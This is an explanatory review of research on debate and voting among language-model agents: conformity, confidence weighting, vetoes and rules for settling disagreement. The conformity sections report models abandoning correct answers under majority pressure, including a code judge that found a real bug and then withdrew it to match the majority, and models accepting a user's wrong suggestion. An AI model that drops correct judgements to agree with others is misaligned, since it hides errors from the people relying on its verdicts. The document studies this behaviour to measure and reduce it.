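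This requires confidence that tracks correctness, and a model's stated confidence may hardly do so. In Ji's panel, the correlation between stated confidence and correctness was only 0.10 in the second round. Verdicts with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, compared with 63% for verdicts with 60% to 70% confidence. Giving more weight to the most confident agents in that panel would have done harm.

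Zhu and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train models to report their confidence more accurately. The models received more reward when they gave high confidence to right answers and low confidence to wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues also trained the models to revise their answers in light of other agents' answers and confidence, with a reward when the final answer was right.

Zhu and colleagues also changed the debate's starting answers by sampling ten instead of five, then keeping five that included as many different answers as possible. The updating rule stays the same, but at least one agent is more likely to start with the right answer. For Qwen2.5 7B, that chance rose from 79% to 91%, and for Llama 3.1 8B from 74% to 90%. The increase for Qwen is surprisingly large, given that the average number of different answers rose only from 1.45 to 1.61.

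Choosing varied samples can lower the share of right answers. If eight of the ten samples are right and the other two contain different mistakes, a random five will contain four right answers on average, but the most varied five will contain only three. An agent that only counts answers would do worse with the varied set. Variety helps only if agents can recognise a right answer.

The table gives accuracy with Qwen2.5 7B on grade-school maths (GSM8K), commonsense questions, exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

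| Method | GSM8K | Commonsense | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among five samples | 90.8% | 80.8% | 76.4% | 33.5% |
| Standard debate | 84.7% | 72.7% | 72.7% | 33.9% |
| Debate with varied first answers | 92.0% | 83.6% | 74.3% | 33.4% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 91.0% | 81.0% | 76.9% | 35.0% |
| Both changes | 93.2% | 82.8% | 76.9% | 36.1% |

Both changes improved debate's poor results, and together they beat the vote on all four sets, but only by 0.5 to 2.6 points. The debates also used at least 25 calls, compared with five for the vote. Training also explains part of the gain. A model that practised choosing among varied answers, with no reward for accurate confidence, scored 35.3% on GPQA, 0.8 points below the version with both changes. Training for accurate confidence made more difference on GSM8K, where the model trained without it scored 89.3%.

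In ordinary debates, the variety of the first answers was only weakly related to whether debate helped. Across 26,624 questions, the correlation was 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama. With that many questions, even a tiny correlation is statistically detectable, but correlations this small would be of little use for predicting which debates are worth running.

### Agents that check what they read

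The counting model also leaves out the main thing a debate is supposed to do, which is let agents look for mistakes in the solutions they read, so that they can change their minds when they find one. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds this to the model of Choi and colleagues as *private critique*. After reading its peers' solutions, an agent adds their answers to its counts as before, then adds more counts according to its own judgement of what it read.

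Critique helps if it favours the right answer more than the agent's existing belief does. Suppose the agent with counts of (3, 2) reads two peers as before and then adds one more count, split 0.9 to 0.1 in favour of the right answer. Its expected belief becomes

$$\frac{3 + 1.2 + 0.9}{5 + 2 + 1} = 0.6375.$$

If the critique had repeated the agent's existing belief, it would have split 0.6 to 0.4 and changed nothing. The extra 0.3, divided by the new total of eight, gives the gain of 3.75 points. By the same calculation, a critique that favoured wrong answers would lower the belief.

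The gains shrink with each round. The total count keeps growing, so the same extra 0.3 in the next round would add only 2.7 points. The agents also read more of the same text each round, which makes their answers more correlated and the final vote less useful. Liu and colleagues expect accuracy to rise for a round or so, level off and perhaps decline, and they saw roughly that pattern on three of their four maths benchmarks.

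They then trained models to be better at critique. During training, a model answers a maths problem several times, and a program picks two of its solutions, usually ones with different answers. In a second step, the model reads both solutions and answers again. It earns a reward for correct answers in both steps. The comparison model had the same kind of reinforcement learning on the same problems, but without the second step.

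After revising their answers once, five Qwen3-8B-Base agents trained in the ordinary way scored 0.6 points lower on average than a vote on their first answers. Five agents trained on rival solutions gained 4.9 points, from 56.7% to 61.6%. With the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base, the gain was 3.5 points after training on rival solutions and 0.1 after ordinary training. With Qwen2.5-3B, the gains were 1.7 and 0.8. These results suggest that ordinary training for problem-solving doesn't reliably teach models, at least small ones, to read other solutions critically.

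But the debate used ten calls and the vote only five. Liu and colleagues also tested votes with the same trained 8B model, using 32 samples on three of the benchmarks and four on the other. Those votes averaged 65.0%, more than the debate's 61.6%, but none of the votes used ten calls, as the debate did. The training clearly improved debate, but it is unclear whether debate was the best use of the calls.

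### A theorem in favour of debate

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They proved that, under their assumptions, debate ends in the right answer more often than a vote on the first answers does.

In their model, an agent's answer depends on its *concept*, or way of understanding the question. In the rolling-circle puzzle, one concept is to compare the two circumferences, which gives the tempting answer of three. Another is to follow the path of the moving circle's centre, which gives four. Agents treat one another's messages as evidence about which concept is right and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities.

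The theorem requires the true concept to fit the question better than its rivals do and to make a right answer more likely. No agent can have ruled out the true concept, and agents' answers must be independent of one another once the concept is fixed. At least one first answer must also come from the true concept, so that correct reasoning can spread from it.

Requiring a seed excludes questions on which every agent starts out wrong in the same way. Even with a seed, Bayes' rule doesn't ensure that the right answer wins. Suppose one agent's message is three times as likely under the true concept as under a false one, while four agents' messages are three times as likely under the false one. Together the five messages divide the odds in favour of the true concept by 27. A single agent can prevail only if its message is far more convincing than the others, perhaps because it contains a step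 that anyone can check.

The independence assumption is also hard to defend. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail if agents copy one another or share strong biases, and both are common in debates among copies of one model. If four agents repeat one mistake, a reader who treats their answers as independent will be far too confident in it. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) uses the same account of concepts to explain why debate can strengthen a correct view when answers vary and entrench a misconception when they are correlated.

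Hu and colleagues report that debate beat majority voting across several benchmarks and models, including tasks with images. Such results don't contradict Choi and colleagues, because the two theorems describe different situations. Yoa and colleagues make this point, which is why the leader in their design consults another agent only if it seems unsure. They prove that the gain in accuracy is at least

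$$P(\text{unsure}) \times \rho \times \delta,$$

where $\rho$ is the chance that a consulted agent offers a correct seed when the leader is unsure, and $\delta$ is how much seeing one raises the leader's chance of being right. If the leader is unsure on 30% of questions, gets a correct seed half the time and gains 20 points from it, accuracy rises by at least three points. The proof assumes that consulting agents with no correct seed to offer does no harm on average. That is a generous assumption, since a wrong message can also talk the leader out of a right answer.

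### Which shared errors an exchange can remove

An exchange adds something to a vote when the group has the right answer, or a means of finding it, but that answer wouldn't win the vote. The clearest case is when only one agent holds the relevant evidence. Suppose five agents are asked when a law took effect, and only one has the amendment that postponed it. A vote would go four to one for the wrong date. If the agent with the amendment quotes it, the others can read it and correct themselves. Ji's agents couldn't help one another in this way because they had all read the same evidence from the start.

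A check can also correct a shared error without new evidence. If four agents all calculate 14 × 12 as 148, a fifth can still correct them by writing out the multiplication, because they can check the working themselves. Similarly, a proposed solution to a logic puzzle is usually much easier to check against the clues than to find. This may be one reason why debate consistently raised the group's accuracy in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), a controlled study of logic puzzles. The improvement was largest when the agents were already strong reasoners, and mixing different models brought a further modest gain.

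An exchange can also combine two partial solutions. If one agent sets a problem up correctly but miscalculates, and another calculates correctly from a bad set-up, both initial answers are wrong, but the second agent could reach the right answer by calculating from the first agent's set-up.

Even then, agents may follow the majority regardless of its reasons, and a final vote can still overrule an agent that was right and had the evidence to prove it.

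If all the agents hold the same false belief and none has evidence or a check that would expose it, more discussion is unlikely to help. Each agent looks for mistakes while holding that belief, and finds that its peers agree. If a model gives the right answer to a question in only 20% of samples, debate in the counting model leaves each agent's expected chance of being right at 20%, and a vote afterwards still favours the wrong answer. The 51 items on which all nine of Kohli's judges were wrong are probably of this kind, as are many of the 49 that no rewriting of Ji's prompts could fix.

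Agents that share a mistaken belief on those questions need help from a source that doesn't share it. The program could give agents different documents, let one of them run a calculation or a search, or include a model that makes different errors. Giving copies of the same model different job titles is a weak substitute. Models from rival companies can share as many errors as models from the same company, so it is worth measuring how often the members of a mixed panel are wrong together before relying on it.

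## Conformity: agreement without persuasion

An exchange can correct a shared error only if the agents check what they read. An agent that changes its answer after a round of debate has not necessarily done this, because the change has at least four possible causes. Another agent may have given it a good argument. The agent may have adopted an answer because others held it, whatever their reasons, which is *conformity*. It may have changed its answer because the program prompted it to think again, and would have done so with no other agents involved. Or the change may be random variation between samples.

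### Separating the causes of a flip

Researchers separate these causes by repeating the revision step with parts of the debate left out.

| What the agent receives | What can cause a flip |
|---|---|
| The original question, in a fresh conversation | Random variation |
| Its earlier answer and a request to reconsider | Random variation; being asked again |
| The same, plus the other agents' answers | The above; the sight of others' answers |
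| The same, plus the other agents' reasons | The above; the arguments |

Each row adds one ingredient, so comparing it with the row above estimates that ingredient's effect. The effect of arguments is the hardest to isolate, because adding them brings in bad arguments as well as good ones and makes the prompt much longer. A model that changes its answer only when arguments are present isn't necessarily responding to a good one.

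In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often GPT-4o changes its answers when no other agents are involved, using 198 graduate-level science questions. They sent each question three times with the same prompt, and two such calls gave different answers 22% of the time on average. They then showed the model one of its earlier answers. It changed 8.8% of its answers when the prompt asked it to answer again and 16.7% when the prompt asked it to *reconsider*. Seeing its earlier answer seems to have made the model more consistent, and a small change in wording nearly doubled the number of flips.

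### Flips that happen without peers

In the main experiment, five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 exam questions and disagreed on 1,040 of them. Each copy then reconsidered its first answer to those questions under three separate conditions. It changed its answer 37.0% of the time when it reconsidered alone, 46.9% when it saw the other copies' answers, and 50.6% in the full debate, when it also saw their reasons. Attributing every change in the full debate to peer influence would therefore greatly overstate that influence.

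Hao and colleagues use a stricter measure. They count an agent as conforming only if it keeps its answer when reconsidering alone but switches to a peer's answer when it sees the answers without reasons. Agents conformed in 960 (29%) of the 3,277 cases in which they had kept their answer alone. Even this figure may be too high, because each agent reconsidered alone only once, and some that kept their answer might have changed it on a second try.

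Conformity helped slightly more often than it hurt. Of the 960 switches, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong and 316 from one wrong answer to another. An earlier version of the paper described 63.6% of the switches as harmful, which is correct only if switches between wrong answers count as harm. Another 487 agents switched to a peer's answer only when they could read the peer's reasons. Of these switches, 146 went from wrong to right and 166 from right to wrong, so agents who needed to see the reasons did not switch more accurately than those who switched on the answer alone.

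Models differ widely in how often they change their answers without seeing those of their peers. When reconsidering alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers to contested questions, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Qwen3-Plus changed fewer, 48%, when it saw its peers' answers. Without the solitary condition for comparison, that 48% would have looked like strong conformity.

In a further test, Hao and colleagues varied how a single peer presented a wrong answer. They chose 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, so the figures are useful for comparing presentations but not for estimating how often debates go wrong.

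| How the peer presented the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| With a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| With generic text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| With a plausible but wrong solution | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer more often when it came with empty text that resembled reasoning, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted it less often. A plausible wrong solution misled all three models the most. The models respond to an argument's content, but that doesn't mean they can find the mistake in it.

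### Seven judges become unanimous

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) followed seven models as they judged code over three rounds of debate. Each model came from a different provider, and the panel included Claude Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The models judged whether 600 solutions to programming problems were correct, and Shu determined the right answers by running each solution against a full set of tests. The judges first gave their verdicts independently. In each later round, each judge saw the other six verdicts and up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, without names and in random order.

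Every judge gave a readable verdict in every round on 291 solutions. The panel was unanimous on 39.5% of these before the debate, 95.2% after one round and 99.3% after three. The accuracy of the majority verdict rose from 91.8% to 92.4%, a gain of two solutions.

When judges changed their verdicts in the first round, 96% of the changes were towards the majority they had just seen. One judge correctly found a bug, then withdrew its objection on the grounds that "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

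Shu's control conditions make this a less clear case of conformity than it appears. The table covers 280 solutions with usable verdicts in every condition.

| What the judges received before their second verdict | Unanimous panels |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet (first verdicts) | 43.2% |
| A request to take a second careful look | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78.2% |
| The other judges' real verdicts | 89.6% |
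| The real verdicts and reasons (full debate) | 93.9% |

About 80% of the rise in unanimity happened when judges took a second look alone. They couldn't copy one another, so many must have independently reached the verdict the others already held. Showing them the others' real verdicts raised unanimity by another 6 points, and adding the reasons raised it by 4.3 more (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1). Eighteen solutions got a unanimous verdict only in the full debate, and six only when the judges saw verdicts without reasons.

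The judges changed between 10.4% and 11.8% of their verdicts in all four conditions, so seeing other verdicts hardly affected how often they changed their minds, but it did affect the direction. "Correct" made up 82% of the random verdicts, regardless of the solution, and about 90% of the changes in that condition went towards the random majority the judge had seen.

The 4.3 points measure what short excerpts added in a design that left little room for argument. Judges saw only the first 400 characters of each explanation and had to give their verdict on the first line of their reply, before writing any analysis. Longer arguments might have had a larger effect.

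The 291 solutions are also an unusually easy sample. Shu dropped a solution as soon as any judge's reply contained no readable verdict, which removed 277 of the 600 in the first round. One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of those cases. The panel had initially split four to three on 31% of the dropped solutions but on only 4% of those that remained. Comparing all 600 solutions before the debate with only the remaining ones afterwards would have overstated the rise in unanimity by about 13 points.

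Following the same solutions throughout avoids that mistake, but it can't show what debate does to the hardest cases. Shu found a similar rise after removing Doubao-Seed-1.6 from the panel, but that check still covered only 298 solutions.

### Debate compared with revising alone

Conformity is a particular worry in mixed teams, where a strong agent may follow weaker ones. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, built three-agent teams from GPT-4o-mini and two weaker models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of revision. Debate lowered accuracy in 15 of 21 comparisons involving mixed teams. Many of the changes were small for samples of 100 questions, even with five repetitions, but some were larger. The accuracy of a team with two Llama agents and one Mistral agent fell from 51.8% to 43.6% on exam questions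 and from 82.6% to 75.8% on grade-school maths. A team with one agent of each kind improved on both, by 5.6 and 3.4 points respectively.

Flips from a right answer to a wrong one outnumbered flips in the other direction. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues also told the agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer, but this didn't reduce the flips from right to wrong and in many cases increased them.

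These results fit conformity, but Wynn and colleagues had no condition in which agents revised alone, so they couldn't tell how many of the flips would have happened anyway. A lone dissenter may also be unsure of its answer, and so easier to sway. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) found this kind of effect when a user, not another agent, suggested a wrong answer. They first asked seven models each question 50 or 100 times to see how much their answers varied. On economics questions, the models accepted the wrong suggestion 10% of the time on average when their answers had never varied, and 38% when they had varied.

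In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) did include agents that revised alone. They ran teams of ten identical agents for three rounds on two hard tests, one of maths problems with large, awkward numbers and one of exam questions, mostly in technical subjects. Agents read their peers' solutions in one condition, solutions to unrelated problems in another, and only their own previous answer in a third. All teams finished with a vote.

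| Model and test | Debate | Unrelated solutions | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, maths | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exam | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, exam | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exam | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Debate never beat revising alone, although it used two to three times as many tokens. With Qwen on the exam, an average of 90% of the agents gave the most common answer after debating, compared with 82% after revising alone, but the vote after debating was right six percentage points less often.

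Conformity probably isn't the main cause of the largest gap in the table, which is for Ministral on maths. Reading its peers' solutions led Ministral to write longer replies, which reached the 350-token limit before giving an answer. The same limit had made 82% of its replies on the exam unusable, so Bertalanič and Fortuna raised it to 1,024 tokens for the exam but kept it at 350 for maths. The remaining differences are smaller, and all but the Qwen maths result come from 100 questions, so the safest conclusion is that debate among these small models gave no benefit over revising alone.

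### Why opinions barely moved

Qian's agents, by contrast, rarely changed their answers. They ran on newer models, including several versions of GPT-5.6, and discussed 50 survey questions on political and social issues in groups of two or three. At each turn, the program prompted an agent to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Depending on the group, agents reported strong agreement with the message they were answering in 71% to 96% of replies in friendly turns and 10% to 19% of replies in hostile turns. Yet 92.2% to 96.6% of the agents' final choices matched their first ones.

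Qian also secretly instructed some agents to oppose the message they were answering. Agents that received this opposition changed their choice 7.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% in ordinary debates.

An agent can agree with a message without adopting its author's answer. For example, it can accept an objection to one of its reasons and keep its conclusion. After a peer disagreed with it, Qwen3.8-27B usually went from agreeing "completely" with its own earlier statement to agreeing "mostly", without choosing a different option.

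Qian's findings are compatible with the rapid convergence in the other experiments, partly because Qian included every question, whereas Hao and colleagues looked only at questions on which the agents disagreed. Qian's agents reported strong agreement with most messages even under neutral instructions, so they often had no reason to switch.

A few changed verdicts can also make many more panel decisions unanimous. In Shu's first round, the judges kept 88% of their verdicts, which isn't far below the share of unchanged choices in Qian's experiment. But changing the other 12%, about 240 of 2,037 verdicts, made the panel unanimous on 162 more solutions. For most of those solutions, only one or two judges had to change their verdicts.

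The type of question may also matter, since rechecking a program can reveal a bug but an opinion question has no correct answer to find. Qian's agents may also have stayed consistent because they could see their own earlier statements. Qwen3.8-27B gave its chosen option a probability of 46% before it had stated an answer and 93% at its next turn. These results don't show that newer models resist conformity in general, because Qian changed the models, questions and format at once.

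### When following the majority makes sense

Following the majority can be reasonable. Suppose four agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. If three agents disagree with the fourth, the odds that the three are right are 0.7² to 0.3², a probability of about 84%. The fourth should switch unless it has a special reason to trust its own answer. But if the other three always make the same mistakes, they count as one vote, and the probability that they are right is only 50%.

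This section uses *conformity* broadly, to include the sensible switch. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it more narrowly, as giving the majority more weight than an agent's private evidence justifies. By that standard, the 84% case counts as good reasoning rather than conformity.

A majority that is usually right may be much less reliable when the agents disagree, and following it changes an answer only in those cases. In the main experiment of Hao and colleagues, a vote on the first answers was right on 76% of all questions. Their figures imply that it was right on about 85% of the questions where the agents agreed and only about 42% of those where they didn't. Individual agents were right on 37% of the contested questions, so following the vote was still reasonable on average. But it could seldom correct a wrong agent. Of the wrong agents that kept their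 answer when reconsidering alone, 49% had no peer with the right answer and only 11% faced a majority that was right.

Even when switching is sensible for an individual agent, it may not improve the group's answer. A vote on the first answers already picks the most common one, so dissenters who adopt it leave the result unchanged. On the contested questions, individual accuracy was 42.2% when agents reconsidered alone and 45.9% in the full debate. But over all 4,900 questions, the final vote was 77.4% accurate in both conditions, and the debate used 57% more tokens.

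Following the majority does the most harm when the dissenter is right and has evidence the others lack, as with the judge that found the bug. GPT-4o agents that held the right answer against four wrong peers switched to a peer's answer 68% of the time when they saw only the peers' answers, and 96% of the time when they also saw the reasons. There were only 98 such cases.

Some models seem to respond mainly to the number of agents on each side. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measured how often a model went along with its peers' wrong answer as more of those peers took its side. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, a single ally relieved much of the pressure on people to agree. Models with up to 4 billion parameters gave in 28% of the time with no allies and 29% with one, but only 3.5% with four allies among seven peers. Models with at least 27 billion parameters gave in 7% of the time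 with no allies, and less often with each added ally.

Discouraging conformity can prevent helpful switches as well as harmful ones. Hao and colleagues could predict fairly well which agents would switch, but not whether the switch would help. When they prompted the 20% of agents most likely to switch to think independently, both kinds of switch became less common, and accuracy didn't measurably change. In a separate test, they gave a similar prompt only to agents they already knew to be right and at high risk of switching. Accuracy in that group rose by 14.6 points, but in practice nobody can select such agents without knowing the answers.

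### Losing disagreement as a warning

A person or program can use disagreement to decide which answers to check, but an exchange may remove the disagreement without correcting the errors. Before Shu's judges debated, their majority was wrong on 24 of the 291 solutions, and the panel was split on 16 of those. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22, all unanimously. In a smaller test on maths problems, one round of debate increased the number of unanimous wrong verdicts from one to seven.

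Those 16 split verdicts are weak evidence that disagreement signals an error. The judges had disagreed on about 60% of the 291 solutions, so finding two-thirds of the errors among them is little better than chance. A close vote was a better warning. Across all 600 solutions, the panel was right on 65% of those it decided by four votes to three, compared with 86% of the rest. Checking only these 98 close decisions would have found about a third of all the errors.

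Shu also tested whether outside evidence could still correct the panel, by replacing one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the tests. One vote can change a seven-member majority only when the split is four to three. Before the debate, the replacement corrected the panel's verdict on two of the 291 solutions and turned no correct verdict into a wrong one. After one round of debate, it changed no verdicts, whichever judge's vote it replaced.

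Anyone using disagreement as a warning should therefore record the agents' independent answers and check the close votes before the debate begins. Keeping the debate short is not enough, because 93% of the rise in unanimity came in the first round. Asking each judge to reconsider alone would also have removed much of the warning signal.

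## Reconciliation: turning disagreement into one answer

If agents still disagree when an exchange ends, the program usually has to turn their answers into one. *Reconciliation* is the rule for doing this, and most designs use one of six such rules.

| Rule | Procedure | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Revision until agreement | Agents revise until a set share of them, often all, give the same answer | Agents change their minds for good reasons |
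| Majority vote | Each agent casts one vote, and the most common answer wins | Agents are about equally accurate and err independently |
| Confidence-weighted vote | Each agent states a confidence, and the program adds up the weight behind each answer | Confident agents are right more often, and errors are independent |
| Judge who reads the transcript | A person or another model reads the exchange and rules | The reader can find the mistakes and doesn't share them |
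| Fixed rule with a veto | The panel accepts an answer unless a set number of agents object | Agents rarely object to good answers |
| Trained model that may overturn the majority | A model trained on questions with known answers keeps or replaces the majority's answer | New questions resemble the training questions |

Rules that can end without a decision also need a fallback. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes a framework that uses the first agent's solution if a vote is still undecided after the last round, so a long debate can end with one agent's answer.

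### One split panel, three answers

Suppose seven agents answer the earlier question about the hall with 14 rows of 12 seats, a quarter of them broken. The right answer is 126. Four agents miscalculate 14 × 12 as 148, subtract a quarter and answer 111, with confidences of 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70. The other three multiply correctly but give the number of broken seats, 42, with confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90.

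A majority vote returns 111, by four votes to three.

The program could take a confidence-weighted vote using the weights from *ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023). A stated confidence of exactly 1 gets a weight of 1. Confidences from 0.9 up to 1 get 0.8, those from 0.8 up to 0.9 get 0.5, those between 0.6 and 0.8 get 0.3, and anything lower gets 0.1. The four agents that answered 111 then have a total weight of 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.6, and the three that answered 42 have 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, so the program returns 42. Adding up the raw confidences would have returned 111, by 3.10 to 2.75.

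A skilled judge could notice that each side made a different mistake and combine the correct multiplication from one with the correct subtraction from the other to get 126, rather than just choosing between two wrong answers as a less skilled judge would.

If any three agents could veto an answer, the panel would reject 111 and return nothing. Agents that revised their answers until they agreed could settle on any of the three, depending on whether they checked one another's working or followed the majority.

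### Weighting votes by confidence

There is a good theoretical case for weighting. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) sets out a 1982 result by Nitzan and Paroush for two-option questions. If voters err independently and each voter's accuracy $p$ is known, the best weight for a vote is

$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With natural logarithms, a voter who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. One 90% voter therefore outweighs two 70% voters but not three. If all voters are equally accurate, their weights are equal and a plain majority vote is the best rule. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves this for panels of language models and uses it to justify plain voting among samples from one model.

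The formula needs each voter's actual accuracy, but a confidence-weighted vote uses the model's own estimate, which may be uninformative. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) had the small model Qwen3-1.7B estimate the probability that its answers were right. A right answer got a higher estimate than a wrong one only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

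Sakai and colleagues instead measured confidence by whether samples agreed with each other. They drew 128 samples per question and divided them into 16 groups of eight. A group whose samples disagreed passed part of its voting weight to groups with similar reasoning. On 12,032 exam questions, this method was 42.2% accurate, compared with 40.7% for a majority vote among the groups. On one philosophy question, it chose the correct answer given by six groups over the wrong answer given by the other ten.

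*ReConcile* was an early attempt to use models' stated confidence. ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 each gave an answer, an explanation and a confidence score, then discussed the question for up to three rounds, stopping early if they agreed. Chen and colleagues rescaled the scores because models tend to state high confidence in nearly everything. On 100 commonsense questions, a vote weighted by these rescaled scores was 79.0% accurate, compared with 77.1% for a majority vote and 74.7% for the most confident model's answer.

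The two-point advantage over a majority vote is weak evidence that weighting helps, since it amounts to about two questions and Chen and colleagues had compared several sets of weights on the same benchmark. The agents also agreed on every question by the third round, and weights can't change the result once agents agree. Using three different models mattered more than weighting, as accuracy fell to 72.2% with three copies of ChatGPT.

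### Voting compared with agreement

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker et al., 2025) compared seven decision rules using three Llama 3 8B agents with different expert roles. Three rules required agreement from more than half, more than two-thirds, or all of the agents. The other four were votes in which agents chose one answer, ranked the answers, divided 25 points among them, or approved as many as they liked. In one test, approval voting left 59% of debates undecided because agents often approved every answer.

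Kaesberg and colleagues found that voting beat agreement by an average of 13.2 points on three reasoning tasks, while agreement beat voting by 2.8 points on three knowledge tests. They therefore recommend voting for reasoning and agreement for knowledge.

The first half of that advice has weak support. Voting led by 26.4 points on murder mysteries, 13.1 on reading comprehension and only 0.2 on commonsense questions. On the mysteries, the small model had trouble following the prompt under the agreement rules, and the large gain did not reappear with Llama 3 70B. In reading comprehension, voting did better on questions whose answers were in the text, and agreement did better on the rest. The voters also had to talk for three rounds before they could vote, while agents under the agreement rules settled after 1.4 rounds on average.

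In legal reasoning, *L-MAD* found that agreement generally worked better with models of at least 30 billion parameters, while voting worked much better with 8-billion-parameter models, which often settled too early on the first or dominant line of reasoning. Because the results vary this much, it is safer to test both rules on the task at hand than to rely on either recommendation.

Kaesberg and colleagues also found that independent work helped. On the commonsense questions, having every agent draft its own answer before the discussion raised accuracy by 3.3 points on average. Having agents look at the previous round's solutions instead of discussing them raised it by 7.4 points under the voting rules. More rounds of discussion before a vote slightly lowered accuracy.

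### Giving a minority a veto

A veto makes sense when agents approve too much. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most checkers accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When any four checkers could reject an item, the panel caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

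Jain and colleagues estimated what share of each model's feedback was valid, and the veto reduced the largest error in those estimates from 4.8% to 2.8%. They needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold, so a new task would need its own labels. The panel still missed more than two-thirds of the invalid feedback.

A veto can block many valid items if agents often object without good reason. If a panel of 14 independent checkers blocks any item that at least four of them reject, it will block about 0.2% of valid items when each checker rejects 4% of them, and about 30% when each rejects 20%.

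### Letting a model overrule the majority

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a program could identify when an outvoted agent was right. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 independently answered 1,754 questions from six benchmarks, then debated for two rounds. They finished split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of those (25.5%).

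In one test, GPT-4o read the full debate and chose the answer. In another, a small trained model made of decision trees decided whether to overturn the majority. It used 22 features of the debate, such as how often agents changed sides and how often they endorsed each side's reasoning. GPT-4o supplied some of these features, including scores for the quality of the reasoning.

| Who could overturn the majority | Right reversals | Wrong reversals | Share right | Change in overall accuracy |
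|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reading the debate | 70 | 94 | 42.7% | −1.4 points |
| Trained gate | 39 | 9 | 81.2% | +1.7 points |

The gate overturned only 48 majorities, compared with GPT-4o's 164, and it left 136 of the 175 correct lone agents outvoted. The gate was trained on splits with known answers and GPT-4o was not, so the comparison doesn't show that language models are generally bad at this task. He and colleagues also tuned the gate's threshold separately for each benchmark, using the same predictions they then scored. With the best single threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain was 1.1 points.

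He and colleagues may overstate GPT-4o's loss in accuracy, because they count the majority as right on all 511 splits where the lone agent was wrong. When a question has more than two possible answers, both sides can be wrong, and then a reversal doesn't lower accuracy. If both sides were wrong in at least 25 of GPT-4o's 94 wrong reversals, it raised accuracy slightly.

Training can also help a language model that reads the solutions itself. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, gave Qwen3-1.7B eight independent solutions to a maths problem and had it write a final one by choosing a solution, correcting it, or combining parts of several. Training rewarded the model only when its final answer was right. On the 2025 AIME contest, the trained model scored 50.0%, compared with 45.9% for a majority vote and 44.9% for the untrained model. The trained model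 also beat the vote on three other contests, while the untrained model beat it on only two of the four.

The gains were largest when few of the eight solutions shared an answer. They also depended on the mix of training problems. Training only on problems where the majority was wrong raised the AIME score to just 46.1%, and training on every available problem, most of them easy, raised it to 46.7%. The model needed practice both at rejecting wrong majority answers and at keeping correct ones.

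### When one outside vote can change the result

A program can also use evidence from outside the panel, such as the result of running some code. If that result replaces one of seven votes on a yes-or-no question, it can change the verdict only if the split was four to three. On any panel of odd size, replacing one vote can change the verdict only if the margin was one vote, because a larger majority can lose a vote and still win.

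Shu writes the resulting change in accuracy as

$$\Delta A = P(m=1)\,[P(\text{fix} \mid m=1) - P(\text{break} \mid m=1)],$$

where $m$ is the margin, "fix" means that the new vote corrects a wrong majority, and "break" means that it overturns a right one. Before Shu's judges debated, 98 of the 600 programs (16.3%) had a margin of one. Replacing a judge's vote with the result of a partial set of tests raised accuracy on those 98 by 5.8 points on average, though the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.1 to 12.6. Over all 600 programs, that is a gain of only 0.163 × 5.8, or about 0.95 points.

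Outside checks should come before the agents see one another's answers. Among the 291 programs that Shu followed throughout, the number of 4–3 splits fell from ten to two after one round of debate and to none after two. Once no close splits remain, even a perfect check can't change a verdict if it counts as only one vote.

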